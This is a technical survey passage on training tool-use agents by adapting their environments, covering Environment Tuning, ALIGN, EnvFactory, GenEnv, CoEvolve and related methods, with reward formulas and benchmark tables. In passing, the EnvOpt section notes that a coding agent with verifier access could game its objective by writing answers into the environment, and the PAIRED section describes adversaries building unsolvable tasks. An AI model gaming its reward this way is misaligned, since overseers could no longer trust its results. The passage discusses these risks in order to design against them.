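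*Don't Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) introduces Environment Tuning, a method for training tool-use agents without demonstrations. The experiments use the multi-turn part of BFCL v3, which has 800 tasks covering 84 tools in eight domains. Each task is a series of user requests, and the agent succeeds only if it passes the checks on every one. A quarter of the tasks are ordinary ("Base"). In the rest, a necessary tool is unavailable, the user leaves out a necessary detail, or the agent has to find what it needs in a long and noisy context. Lu and colleagues trained on 100 tasks of each type and tested on the remaining 400.

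Stage 1 teaches the agent to write valid tool calls. The reward is

$$R_1 = I\left(\frac{N - C_{\text{format}}}{N} + \frac{C_{\text{correct}}}{C_{\text{correct}} + C_{\text{error}}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of turns, $C_{\text{format}}$ is the number of badly formatted ones, and $C_{\text{correct}}$ and $C_{\text{error}}$ count the calls with valid and invalid arguments. $I$ is 1 if the agent calls any tool and 0 if it calls none. A calendar agent that formats three turns out of four properly and makes three valid calls and one invalid call earns 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, out of a maximum of 2. Valid arguments don't have to be the right ones, so the agent loses nothing here by listing Wednesday's events when the user asked about Thursday.

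Stage 2 begins training the agent to complete tasks, using only the Base type. It introduces rewritten error messages and partial credit, both described below. Stage 3 keeps these aids and adds the three harder task types. Stage 4 keeps the same tasks and reward but restores the original error messages, because the agent will face them in the evaluation environment. *Environments as Scaffold* proposes a related way of withdrawing help, in which the environment first guides the agent's actions and later only enriches its observations.

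Training moves to the next stage once validation accuracy stops rising and the gradient norm, one of RAGEN's warning signs, is stable. The 100 validation tasks come from the BFCL data not used for training. All 400 tasks in that data serve as the test set, so the two sets seem to overlap. The agent never trains on these tasks, but using some of them to decide when to end a stage could slightly inflate the test scores.

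This rule also brings Environment Tuning close to joint adaptation, because the timing of the stages depends on the agent's progress. But Lu and colleagues set the content and order of the stages in advance, and no task, hint or reward changes in response to a particular agent's mistakes, so the method mainly adapts the environment.

### Better error messages and partial credit

In one BFCL task, the agent has to find the price of a flight to a town called Pinehaven, and it enters the town's name where the tool requires an airport code. The original tool returns "No available route for the given airports" for this kind of mistake. An agent that got this message in a similar task told its user that there were no flights. The rewritten message begins "Invalid airport code[s]: destination airport 'Pinehaven'" and adds that another tool can find the code for a city. The agent then looks up the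 code, tries again and gets the price.

The new message points to the missing step without giving the airport code, so the agent still has to find the right tool and use it. Other rewritten messages explain a tool's rules. In BFCL's file system, for instance, the agent cannot delete a file by its full path, but a generic "not found" error would suggest that the file doesn't exist.

Partial credit comes from what Lu and colleagues call a progress reward. For each of the $T$ user requests in a task, the environment checks whether the agent left the system in the correct state and whether its tool calls returned the correct results. Each check scores 0 or 1, and the total is

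$$R_P = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{\text{state}} \cdot r_t^{\text{exec}}.$$

An agent that handles three out of four requests correctly gets 0.75, whereas the benchmark's own scoring would give it 0. This partial credit can provide a training signal even when every attempt in a group fails. If two of eight attempts complete half the requests and the other six complete none, their rewards are 0.5 and 0. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the two better attempts each get an advantage of about 1.73, the same as if they had completed every request.

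The progress reward also limits the claim that demonstrations are unnecessary. The agent never imitates a solution, but scoring it requires the correct state and results after every request. BFCL includes these, but someone starting from a new set of company tools would have to work them out, which takes much of the effort that writing demonstrations would.

### What the training achieved

Lu and colleagues applied the method to four models. The last two in this table are versions of Llama-3.1-8B that other developers had already fine-tuned for tool use. The scores are success rates in percent on the BFCL v3 multi-turn test tasks, which use the original error messages.

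| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.00 | 36.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.48 | 28.25 |
| ToolACE-2-Llama-3.1-8B | 37.99 | 47.18 |
| watt-tool-8B | 35.74 | 54.34 |

These are large gains from 400 problems. But xLAM-2-8B, a model of similar size that learned from a large set of synthetic demonstrations, scores 70.50% on the same benchmark. The two models that had already learned from demonstrations also scored well above the two that hadn't. On familiar tools, an agent can improve without demonstrations, but it does better with them. Lu and colleagues argue that the ranking changes on unfamiliar tools, which a later section examines.

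The next table follows Qwen2.5-7B through the four stages and compares it with direct GRPO training on all 400 tasks.

| Training | Average | Base | Missing tool | Missing detail | Long context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.00 | 9.33 | 9.33 | 6.33 | 3.00 |
| Direct GRPO | 17.42 | 20.00 | 24.67 | 14.67 | 10.33 |
| After Stage 1 | 15.50 | 19.00 | 22.33 | 9.33 | 11.33 |
| After Stage 2 | 25.83 | 32.00 | 33.67 | 20.00 | 17.67 |
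| After Stage 3 | 32.00 | 44.67 | 34.33 | 25.33 | 23.67 |
| After Stage 4 | 36.92 | 50.33 | 40.33 | 29.33 | 27.67 |

Stage 1 brings the model almost level with direct GRPO, although its reward doesn't measure whether the agent did what the user asked. Many of the untrained model's failures must therefore have been badly written tool calls. The direct GRPO run already included the progress reward, so partial credit alone can't account for the final gap of 19.5 points. The gap must come from the stages, the rewritten messages and any difference in the amount of training. In Stage 4, the score rises by almost five points after the hints are removed, so the agent had learned something it could use without them.

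Each row adds training to the one above it, so the table can't separate the effect of a stage's content from the effect of extra practice. The system prompt also changes at Stage 3, with new instructions to try other tools before asking the user for a missing detail and not to invent a call when a tool or detail is missing. Under the definitions used here, that is a change to the policy. It probably explains only part of the Stage 3 gain, because the success rate with missing tools barely changed while the rate on Base tasks rose by more than 12 points.

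Lu and colleagues also removed the two aids one at a time, again with Qwen2.5-7B. The rewritten messages improved performance by over 20% on tasks with a missing tool or a missing detail. Replacing the progress reward with a single pass-or-fail reward made little difference on Base tasks, but the agent then scored close to zero on the two harder types. They don't say how many runs these comparisons are based on.

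One further experiment counts against the idea that feedback matters more than the learning rule. Lu and colleagues gave GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model a weight of 0.1, a hundred times the conventional value. When they removed the penalty in Stage 2, the agent's output lost its variety and validation accuracy fell sharply, even with the hints and the progress reward in place. The conventional weight of 0.001 only delayed the collapse, so the learning rule still needed careful tuning. A strong penalty may also do harm, since the RAGEN-2 experiments linked it to reasoning that ignores the task. Lu and colleagues monitored entropy, which can't detect that problem.

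### A frozen policy with a better interface

Environment Tuning still trains the model, so its results reflect both better feedback and a changed policy. A stricter test keeps the policy frozen and changes only what passes between the agent and its environment. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) do this with a system called ALIGN in *Agent-Environment Alignment via Automated Interface Generation*.

The main example comes from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. When an agent tries an invalid action, such as opening a drawer from across the room, the game returns "Nothing happens." The agent may take this to mean that the drawer is empty. The game returns the same message when the object isn't there, so the agent can't tell which mistake it made.

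ALIGN generates a two-part layer of Python code around the environment. InferRules gives the agent the environment's unstated rules at the start of a task, such as that it must go to an object before opening it. WrapStep adds an explanation to the environment's output after each action. The environment's states, actions and success checks stay the same.

To write the layer, one language model reads the agent's failed rollouts and suggests misunderstandings that might explain them. It then tests each suggestion by acting in the environment. A second model writes code to fix the confirmed problems and checks in the environment that the code works. The agent then tries the training tasks again, and the process repeats with any remaining failures. Liu and colleagues freeze the finished layer before testing.

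The interface improved all five prompting methods tested with a frozen Qwen2.5-7B model, on every benchmark. The methods ranged from plain action selection to majority voting over several attempts. Average success on ALFWorld rose by 45.67 percentage points, with the plain agent going from 13.43% to 60.45%. The average gains were smaller on ScienceWorld (10.07 points), WebShop (6.59) and M³ToolEval, a test of multi-turn tool use (6.39). ALFWorld's replies were unusually poor, so its result is a bad guide to what better messages would do in general.

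The interface mainly helped agents recover from errors. The share of ALFWorld actions that fell within a run of two or more invalid ones dropped from 80% to 29%. Removing WrapStep lowered average success by 31.79 points, while removing InferRules lowered it by only 6.72. The rules that InferRules supplies at the start resemble an ordinary prompt and could count as part of the policy, but most of the benefit came from WrapStep, which clearly belongs to the environment.

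Checking each proposed change in the environment was essential. Without those checks, the plain agent's success rate rose from 13.43% to 22.39% after one round, then fell to zero in the second round and stayed there. Changing the sampling temperature gave nearly the same result. A model that rewrites an environment can therefore make it unusable within two rounds.

Liu and colleagues also tried the interface with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning, which allows a rough comparison between improving the interface and training the policy. With the interface, the untrained model scored at most 69.40% across the five prompting methods. The trained model scored 89.55% without the interface and 92.54% with it. So on this benchmark, training the policy helped more than improving the interface, and doing both was only slightly better than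 training alone. However, the trained model reached those scores only with the prompt format it was trained on. With the plain agent's format, it scored 35.04%, and the interface raised this to 55.97%.

Training also costs much more than building an interface. All eight rounds of interface generation for ALFWorld cost about $9.40, and the finished interface makes no model calls. An interface built for one model also helped others, though usually by less. It added 17.46 points for Qwen2.5-14B on ALFWorld and 5.97 for Llama-3.1-8B. With Qwen3-8B it raised success from 15.67% to 47.76%, but rules in the agent's prompt did slightly better, at 52.24%. One likely reason is that the interface doesn't recognize some of Qwen3-8B's actions because they are worded differently.

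Unlike Environment Tuning, ALIGN changes the environment used to evaluate the agent. The tasks and success checks stay the same, but the agent reads better messages during the test and would also need them when deployed. This suits a company that controls its own tools, but it doesn't help an agent that has to work with someone else's website.

### Where a better interface stops helping

*Aegis* (2025) recommends that developers improve an agent's environment first and consider fine-tuning only if that isn't enough, mostly because changing a tool is quicker and easier to understand than changing a model's weights. In its experiments, however, the environment changes didn't improve xLAM-2-8B's performance on file-system tasks, because most of the remaining failures came from not following the user's instructions, which a clearer tool message can't fix.

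More recent models still benefit from adapted environments, but increasingly through lower costs. *EnvOpt* (Li, Mao et al., 2026) optimizes environments that many tasks share, such as a company's message history and documents. A coding agent reads another agent's rollouts and reorganizes the material for it, for example by building a small database, converting emails to plain text or adding a faster search tool. The coding agent keeps a change if the other agent's costs fall and its answers seem no worse.

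The table shows results on AutomationBench, a set of office tasks, averaged over three runs of 200 test tasks. The coding agent optimized the environment only for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the other models used the same optimized environment.

| Model | Success rate before | Success rate after | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.33% | 16.67% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 19.17% | 24.67% | 89% |
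| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.50% | 33.33% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.83% | 35.17% | 68% |

The gain in success rate shrinks from 14 points for the weakest model to just over one for the strongest, while costs fall by at least two-thirds for every model. A strong model can apparently find what it needs in a badly organized workspace, but doing so takes a lot of work. This pattern isn't surprising, since the method's stated objective is to lower cost without hurting the success rate. The optimization itself cost about $150.

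The coding agent has no access to the verifiers for its training tasks. If it did, it could cut costs by writing the answers into the environment, so that the other agent would only have to read them. A separate validation set, which does have verifiers, determines when to stop.

### Building environments in bulk

Better messages help only when an environment and a set of tasks already exist. Real services are slow and expensive to train on, and an agent that is still learning could damage them. A language model can imitate a service's replies, but it may return results that the real service never would. Another option is to have language models write small working services as ordinary code. In their survey of environment engineering, Li and colleagues call this symbolic synthesis, as opposed to neural synthesis, in which a trained network generates the replies.

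*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process. A search agent looks for gaps in the current collection, reads real documentation for services that might fill them, and writes a specification for a new set of tools. For a calendar service, the specification would list tools for finding, creating and moving events, with the inputs and outputs of each. A coding agent then designs a database for the service's records and writes Python code for every tool, so that moving an event changes its stored time.

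A third agent writes tests to check that the tools match the specification, run, return the expected results, and change the database correctly after each call. If a test fails, the coding agent gets a report on the likely cause and tries again until everything passes or it runs out of attempts. About 93% of builds succeed, and each takes roughly three minutes. Xu and colleagues produced 85 environments and 842 tools in areas such as commerce, finance, travel and office work.

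Next, the system needs tasks that make sense. Choosing tools at random could produce a request to move an event that the agent has no way to identify. EnvFactory therefore builds a graph that links each tool to the tools that can use its output as input. Before adding a tool to a task, it checks where each required input will come from. The user might provide a date but wouldn't know an event's internal ID, so the system works backward and adds a tool that lists events. A language model then turns the sequence of tools into a conversation and makes the requests less explicit, as a real user would. For example, "Move event 4417 to 11:00" might become "Can we do the budget meeting later that morning?"

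To produce reference solutions, a model attempts each task several times in the finished environment, and the pipeline picks the best attempt and removes unnecessary steps. If the model misunderstands the request in every attempt, the reference solution will be wrong, and training on it will reward agents for the same misunderstanding. The tests on the code can't catch this, because the tools may work perfectly even when the reference solution is wrong.

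The training reward combines two comparisons with the reference:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1-\alpha)R_{\text{state}} - \gamma P_{\text{length}}.$$

$R_{\text{traj}}$ measures how closely the agent's tool calls match the reference calls, $R_{\text{state}}$ measures whether the database ends up in the same state, and $P_{\text{length}}$ penalizes unnecessarily long sequences. The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ balance these terms. Both comparisons are needed because looking up information doesn't change the database, so the final state can't show whether the agent looked up the right information, while matching calls alone would penalize an agent that found a different but equally good route. Weighting the two comparisons equally worked best in the experiments.

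Xu and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on 1,622 generated conversations, then trained them with GRPO on another 953. The scores below are percentages, measured before training, after fine-tuning and after GRPO. MCP-Atlas tests agents on real tool servers. The τ²-bench score is the average over its three domains.

| Model | BFCL v3 multi-turn | MCP-Atlas | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.75 → 23.25 → 28.38 | 1.03 → 1.72 → 3.09 | 14.61 → 15.57 → 15.11 |
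| Qwen3-4B | 33.50 → 44.25 → 48.50 | 4.12 → 7.90 → 9.97 | 25.25 → 25.25 → 30.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.25 → 46.50 → 49.00 | 5.15 → 8.25 → 13.75 | 32.30 → 32.71 → 33.67 |

Training in generated environments therefore carries over to tests that other people built, including one with real servers, though scores there remain low. In the telecom domain of τ²-bench, all three models scored lower after training than before, which the benchmark averages don't show. The 8B model fell from 21.93% to 13.16%.

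The generated environments also didn't remove the need for demonstrations. When Xu and colleagues used GRPO without fine-tuning the models on them first, the 4B model still improved on BFCL, from 33.50% to 41.38%, but the 8B model gained only about three points and got worse on τ²-bench. The agents learned more reliably with the demonstrations, which a larger model wrote rather than a person.

### Does adding environments help?

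There is still little evidence that building thousands of environments would produce better agents, even if language models can build them cheaply. Xu and colleagues repeated the training with random subsets of 50 and 75 of their 85 environments, and BFCL performance rose with the number of environments at all three model sizes. They describe diminishing returns because going from 50 to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step adds 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second would help less even if every environment were equally valuable. Smaller subsets probably also contain fewer tasks, in which case the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more training data.

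Comparing separate collections of environments doesn't settle the matter either. Xu and colleagues tested models trained with two other generated sets, AWM and EnvScaler. The last two columns give each model's average score over BFCL, MCP-Atlas, τ²-bench and VitaBench, another test of conversational agents.

| Training set | Environments | Tasks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | – | 24.09 | 29.23 |
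| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 25.47 | 28.65 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 29.56 | 32.72 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 30.77 | 33.40 |

The largest collection gives the smallest gain, and the 8B model trained on it scores slightly below the untrained one. The number of environments therefore probably doesn't matter more than everything else about them. But the three teams also used different tasks and training methods, and AWM had no supervised stage, so the ranking doesn't prove that EnvFactory's environments are better. EnvScaler also scores higher than EnvFactory on multi-turn BFCL with the 8B model, 51.88% to 49.00%.

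*Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2026) takes a similar approach but trains agents in stages. They first learn general tool use across many simulated environments, then specialize in one area. Nobody has yet established how performance depends on the number and variety of environments, and Li and colleagues list such scaling laws as a goal for future research in their survey. They also find that methods for checking whether an environment works correctly are well developed, while methods for measuring its diversity, difficulty and realism are not. Without a measure of diversity, a developer can't tell whether a new environment adds a new skill or repeats what earlier ones covered.

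### Handwritten hints, missing faults and fixed schedules

A fair objection to Environment Tuning is that its hints depend on knowing the domain. Someone has to notice that the flight tool needs an airport code and that the file system rejects full paths, and repeat this work for each new set of tools. Lu and colleagues leave automatic hints and curricula to future work. ALIGN addresses this objection well by finding such problems from failed rollouts and writing the explanations itself. But it still needs a signal of success or failure and a strong model to write the code; Qwen2.5-7B could not complete the process on its own. It also discards any suspected problem that it can't confirm by experiment.

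Automatic hints can also reveal too much. Liu and colleagues examined all 312 messages in their generated interfaces and found that 21 went beyond the environment's rules and described how to carry out a procedure. All 21 came from the two benchmarks that had only one or two training tasks per split. With so few examples, the model that writes the hints can easily present a solution to one task as a general rule. None of the ALFWorld interface's messages contained task-specific guidance, so the large gain on that benchmark doesn't depend on it.

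Another weakness of generated environments is that they are too reliable. EnvFactory instructs its coding agent never to simulate network requests, never to read the real clock and to avoid randomness where possible. Xu and colleagues also removed failed tool calls from the demonstrations. The finished services can still return errors, for example when an account has too little money. But an agent trained on them won't encounter a request that times out, or a calendar that another person edits while the agent is working.

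These restrictions are reasonable because if a random network failure ruins one attempt in a group, GRPO penalizes the agent's actions even though they didn't cause the failure. Developers could instead add faults deliberately and give every attempt in a group the same ones. BFCL v4 already includes random network failures in its web-search tests, so the idea is practical. It is still unclear whether artificial faults prepare an agent for real ones, and this will be hard to determine without better measures of realism.

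The hardest objection to answer is about the schedule. Environment Tuning used the same stages for Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 7%, and for watt-tool-8B, which started at 36% and had already learned to call tools. The rule for changing stages depends on average validation accuracy, which can hide a mix of tasks that the agent always solves and tasks that it always fails. The progress reward can still distinguish better failures from worse ones, but it can't make a mastered task useful for training again.

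A fixed schedule is easy to inspect and repeat, and it keeps comparisons between agents fair. That helps research, but it matters less to someone who only wants the best agent. *EnvHarness* (2026) instead has a designer model adjust each environment to suit the agent training in it. The designer's instructions include a warning that an impossible task is as useless for training as a trivial one. To follow that advice, the designer needs information about what the agent can currently do.

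## Adapting both: tasks that follow the agent's ability

The rollouts that train an agent also show what it can currently do, so joint adaptation uses them both to update the agent and to choose its next tasks.

The argument for adapting tasks to the agent's ability is that a fixed set can become less useful for training as the agent improves. Suppose the calendar agent trains on 100 tasks and solves 40 of them half the time and the other 60 only 2% of the time. With eight attempts per task, about 49% of its groups of attempts contain both a success and a failure. After some training, it solves the 40 easier tasks 97% of the time, while its success rate on the 60 hard ones has barely changed. Only 18% of its groups are now mixed, because nearly every task is either mastered or out of reach. The average success rate hides this problem, since it has risen from 21% to 40%, which looks like a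 sensible level of difficulty.

Choosing more carefully among the 100 tasks wouldn't help much, since none of them is now of intermediate difficulty for the agent. The agent needs intermediate tasks, such as finding an hour that suits two people before finding one that suits five. Which tasks are intermediate depends on the agent and changes as it learns, so a person can't easily write them all in advance. A program could write them, but it would need its own objective, and the most obvious one works badly.

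### Why a reward for failure leads to impossible tasks

Reinforcement learning researchers met this problem well before they trained language model agents. In adversarial environment design, one program, the adversary, builds levels such as mazes, and a second, the policy, learns to solve them. The adversary looks for the level $\theta$ that minimizes $U_\theta(\pi)$, the average return of policy $\pi$ on that level. This should expose the policy's weaknesses, but the adversary can also get the best possible score by building a maze with no exit, from which the policy learns nothing.

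Dennis and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2020 with PAIRED, which trains a second agent on the same levels. The level builder's reward is the regret, or how much better the second agent does than the first:

$$\text{Regret}(\theta) = U_\theta(\pi^{\text{second}}) - U_\theta(\pi^{\text{first}}).$$

The second agent stands in for the best possible policy, which nobody knows. The table applies both rewards to four invented calendar tasks.

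| Task | First agent succeeds | Second agent succeeds | Reward for failure | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a meeting in an empty week | 95% | 98% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find an hour that suits three people | 30% | 80% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Find a free hour in a fully booked week | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Any request, with a verifier that passes at random | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 |

A generator trained on the first agent's failures would converge on the fully booked week, while one trained on regret would converge on the three-person meeting. The second agent's 80% success rate on that meeting shows that the task is possible and that the first agent has something to learn. Regret also gives the generator no reason to favor tasks with a random verifier, because a better agent scores no higher on them on average.

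The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on the second agent's ability. If a task is solvable but neither agent has solved it yet, its estimated regret is zero, the same as for an impossible task. PAIRED also has to run and train the second agent, which takes a lot of compute when each rollout is a long series of language model calls.

WebRL (Qi et al., 2024) was an early system of this kind for language model agents. It trains agents to use websites and writes new instructions based on ones the agent failed to carry out. This targets the agent's weak points without a second agent. Because some of the failed instructions may be impossible for any agent, WebRL filters the new ones before training on them.

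Later systems mostly use the agent's own success rate to look for tasks that it solves on some attempts and fails on others. This excludes both impossible tasks and tasks the agent has already mastered.

### GenEnv: training the task writer to aim for 50%

*GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a reward for a task generator. The paper calls the generator an environment simulator, but the generator writes whole tasks and doesn't predict the results of actions. Each task includes a goal, descriptions of the available tools, and a way to check the result, such as a reference answer. The generator and the agent both start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

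After the agent attempts a batch of $n$ task variations and solves $k$ of them, the generator's reward depends on the success rate $\hat{p} = k/n$:

$$R_{\text{env}}(\hat{p}) = \exp\left(-\beta(\hat{p} - \alpha)^2\right).$$

The target $\alpha$ is 0.5, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward falls as the agent's success rate moves away from it. Guo and colleagues don't give a value for $\beta$, so this example uses 10. If the agent solves four tasks out of eight, the reward is 1. If it solves two, the reward is $\exp(-10 \times 0.25^2) \approx 0.54$, and if it solves none or all eight, the reward is about 0.08.

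The two models take turns within each of ten training epochs:

1. The generator writes a batch of tasks, and the agent attempts them. For structured tool calls the agent has to match the expected call exactly. Free-form answers get a similarity score between 0 and 1.
2. GRPO updates the agent on these scores.
3. The success rate of each batch determines the generator's reward. The generator then trains on its own past tasks as if they were demonstrations, with a weight proportional to $\exp(\lambda R_{\text{env}})$, where $\lambda$ is 1. Two limits keep it close to its starting version.
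4. The agent's well-formed rollouts join a growing pool, which later epochs sample from so that the agent keeps practicing earlier material.

Step 3 also excludes any batch whose success rate is more than 0.1 from the target, so the generator trains only on batches between 40% and 60%. With $\beta$ at 10, rewards in that range run from 0.90 to 1, so the weights differ by only about 10%. Unless $\beta$ is much larger, this filter matters more than the exact shape of the reward, and the generator is in effect copying whichever of its batches happened to land near 50%. The agent's success rate on generated tasks started at 13.8%, so the generator probably had few usable batches early on.

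Another weakness is that $\hat{p}$ averages over attempts at different variations of a task, so a batch of half mastered and half impossible tasks would still earn the generator the full reward. The supporting theory avoids this case by assuming that each type of task has a single success rate, $p$. Under that assumption, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which equals $\frac{1}{4} - (p - \frac{1}{2})^2$, so aiming for a 50% success rate also maximizes the signal.

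Guo and colleagues also prove that the reward ranks types of task correctly if the agent makes enough attempts. If one type's true success rate lies $\Delta_1$ from the target and another's lies $\Delta_2$ from it, with $\Delta_2$ the larger, the chance of ranking them wrongly is at most

$$4\exp\left(-\tfrac{2}{9}(\Delta_2 - \Delta_1)^2 n\right).$$

For types with success rates of 50% and 20%, the difference is 0.3, and the bound stays above 1 until $n$ reaches about 70. The bound is loose, so actual mistakes would be rarer than it allows, but it guarantees nothing for small batches.

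The table shows percentage scores for the 7B model before and after GenEnv training, and for a model ten times larger without it. API-Bank tests tool calls, Bamboogle consists of questions that take several steps to answer, and TravelPlanner tests planning itineraries that meet a list of constraints.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | With GenEnv | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 14.2 | 54.5 | 63.5 |
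| BFCL | 7.0 | 41.8 | 35.3 |
| API-Bank | 61.6 | 79.1 | 54.9 |
| Bamboogle | 68.0 | 76.0 | 69.6 |
| TravelPlanner | 14.3 | 16.6 | 20.5 |
| Average | 33.0 | 53.6 | 48.8 |

The gains are large except on travel planning, but the first two rows measure easier tasks than the benchmark names suggest. Guo and colleagues split each ALFWorld chore into single steps and score them separately, so the agent never has to recover from its own earlier mistakes. They also score each BFCL turn independently, and only on the long-context tasks. Neither figure is comparable with the whole-task success rates in earlier sections. The paper doesn't report the number of runs. Because the baseline is an untrained model, the gains also include whatever ordinary training on the 544 original examples would have achieved.

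The success rate on generated tasks gives some evidence that the generator followed the agent's ability. It rose from 13.8% and then stayed between roughly 40% and 60% for most of training. The rise alone proves little, since an improving agent would also do better on tasks of constant difficulty. But on such tasks the rate would probably have kept rising, so the leveling off is better evidence. Guo and colleagues also take the growth in the agent's average response, from 137 to 204 tokens by the sixth epoch, as a sign of harder tasks. This is weak evidence, because reinforcement learning can make a model write more even when its tasks stay the same.

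GenEnv trains its generator to produce tasks that the agent solves about 50% of the time, so the agent can keep improving while its training curve stays flat.

### CoEvolve: turning signs of weakness into new tasks

GenEnv's generator learns how hard a batch was but not what went wrong in it. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvolve*, use the content of the rollouts as well. Their system trains the agent with GRPO on 100 tasks that another language model wrote after exploring the environment without guidance. Every ten training steps it looks through the agent's recent rollouts for three signals:

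- A forgetting signal appears when the agent fails a task that it solved within a recent window of attempts.
- A boundary signal appears when the agent's attempts at one task, made with the same weights, include both successes and failures.
- A rare signal appears when a rollout contains a pattern of actions that accounts for less than a set share of all patterns so far, for example 5%.

The boundary signal is a mixed group, so CoEvolve uses these groups to train the agent and also writes new tasks near them. The forgetting signal can flag tasks that the agent hasn't forgotten. Suppose the agent's true success rate on a task stays at 50% and the window covers five earlier attempts. The chance that the latest attempt fails and at least one of the five succeeded is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.5^5)$, or about 48%. Many "forgotten" tasks are probably just tasks that the agent solves about half the time.

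To turn a signal into a new task, a larger model, Qwen3-Max, first reads the marked rollout and summarizes what seems to have gone wrong. It then uses that summary to try out actions in the environment, in several separate runs of several steps each. For example, if the calendar agent keeps failing to move weekly meetings, Qwen3-Max might list some repeating events, change one, and find that the tool changes the whole series unless the request includes a date. The system records every action and observation, and a language model turns the record into a request that a user might make and a sequence of actions that fulfills it.

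Before this pair enters the training set, a language model agent carries it out in the real environment. CoEvolve keeps the task if the agent achieves the objective, or falls short but still earns a positive reward from the environment, and discards it otherwise. The share of tasks that pass rose from 71% to a peak of 85% during training and settled around 80%. Executing the solution proves that the actions are possible, but the request may still describe them badly, a problem discussed in a later section.

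In one AppWorld task that this process produced, the agent has to like every song in a Spotify queue that the user hasn't already liked. It must fetch two lists, find the difference and like each remaining song, which took 11 steps. For comparison, Yang and colleagues show an original AppWorld task in which the agent has to find how many people follow the artist of the current song. That took eight steps, nearly all of them lookups.

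They trained three models for 120 steps in each environment. AppWorld has a normal test set and a harder one. The BFCL scores cover only the ordinary "Base" tasks. All scores are percentages.

| Model | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, harder | BFCL v3 Base | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.19 → 27.98 | 0.72 → 8.39 | 13.50 → 61.50 | 3.08 → 22.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.67 → 35.71 | 7.91 → 17.03 | 26.50 → 63.00 | 11.72 → 27.30 |
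| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31.55 → 54.76 | 19.90 → 31.65 | 43.50 → 67.00 | 22.64 → 40.78 |

The average gains are 19.43, 15.58 and 18.14 points. These averages also include two stricter AppWorld scores, which count a scenario only if the agent completes all of its related tasks. For the two smaller models, BFCL accounts for nearly half of the average gain. On the harder AppWorld tasks, the 7B model still fails more than 90% of the time.

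These gains are relative to untrained models, and plain GRPO on the fixed starting tasks accounts for most of them, as a later section discusses. Finding weaknesses and writing tasks takes only about 10% of training time on AppWorld and 13% on BFCL. However, Qwen3-Max, a far stronger model than the ones being trained, does much of this work, so some of CoEvolve's success comes from the stronger model's knowledge. When Qwen3-4B explored the BFCL environment itself, the trained agent reached 56.5%, compared with 63.0% when Qwen3-Max explored it.

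### COvolve: policies and environments written as code

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) is a separate project despite the nearly identical name, and it brings back the adversary that PAIRED was meant to replace. A language model, GPT-5.2, writes both the environments and the policies as Python programs. No weights change, and the language model never acts in the environment. A finished policy might be a few functions that plan a path through a maze and collect the right keys. COvolve only partly fits the subject of this report, since its agent is a program that a language model wrote. But because the environments and policies are readable code, it is easy to see how they change in response to each other.

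The system runs in three settings: grid mazes with locked doors, a two-dimensional space with obstacles, and the CARLA driving simulator. In each iteration, GPT-5.2 first writes several variants of the current policy, and the system keeps the one with the highest success rate on the newest level. The system then runs every policy so far on every level so far, for 100 episodes per pair, and uses a table of the success rates to compute the best mixture of the policies. Finally, GPT-5.2 writes several variants of the current level, and the system keeps the one on which that mixture does worst.

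This is a two-player zero-sum game, because whatever the policy side gains, the environment side loses. The mixture guards against forgetting. A policy written for the newest maze may fail in older ones, and a system that kept only the latest policy would lose the earlier skills. If $m_{ij}$ is the success rate of policy $i$ on level $j$, COvolve chooses the probabilities $p_i$ that maximize the success rate on the mixture's worst level:

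$$p^\star = \arg\max_{p}\, \min_{j} \sum_i p_i\, m_{ij}.$$

In game theory this is a mixed Nash strategy, meaning that no level in the archive can bring the mixture's score below the guaranteed minimum.

For example, suppose an old policy succeeds 90% of the time on an old maze and 20% on a new one, while a new policy succeeds 30% of the time on the old maze and 80% on the new one. If the system uses the old policy with probability $p$, its success rate is $0.3 + 0.6p$ on the old maze and $0.8 - 0.6p$ on the new one. At $p \approx 0.42$, both rates are 55%, compared with a worst-case rate of 20% for the old policy alone and 30% for the new policy alone.

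The mixture improves only the worst case. Each policy in the example averages 55% across the two mazes, and so does the mixture. No mixture can have a higher average than its best member. No single policy has kept both skills, either. The system draws one policy at random before each episode and uses it throughout, so it sometimes uses the wrong one for the maze. Choosing the right policy for each maze would raise the scores to 90% on one and 80% on the other.

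Since the environment side gains when the agent fails, it would build mazes with no route to the goal if nothing stopped it. Sygkounas and colleagues use handwritten checks to prevent this. In the mazes, a search algorithm confirms that the agent can collect the keys it needs and reach the goal. In the obstacle course, a similar search confirms that there is a path wide enough for the agent. For driving, the instructions to GPT-5.2 forbid buses and trucks, which could block the road, and require that at least one safe way of driving exists. This kind of adversary works well when a program can compute whether a task is solvable, as it can for a maze. No such program exists for a request like "tidy up my calendar before the trip", which is why GenEnv and CoEvolve depend on attempts by an agent. Sygkounas and colleagues suggest regret as a more principled control for future work.

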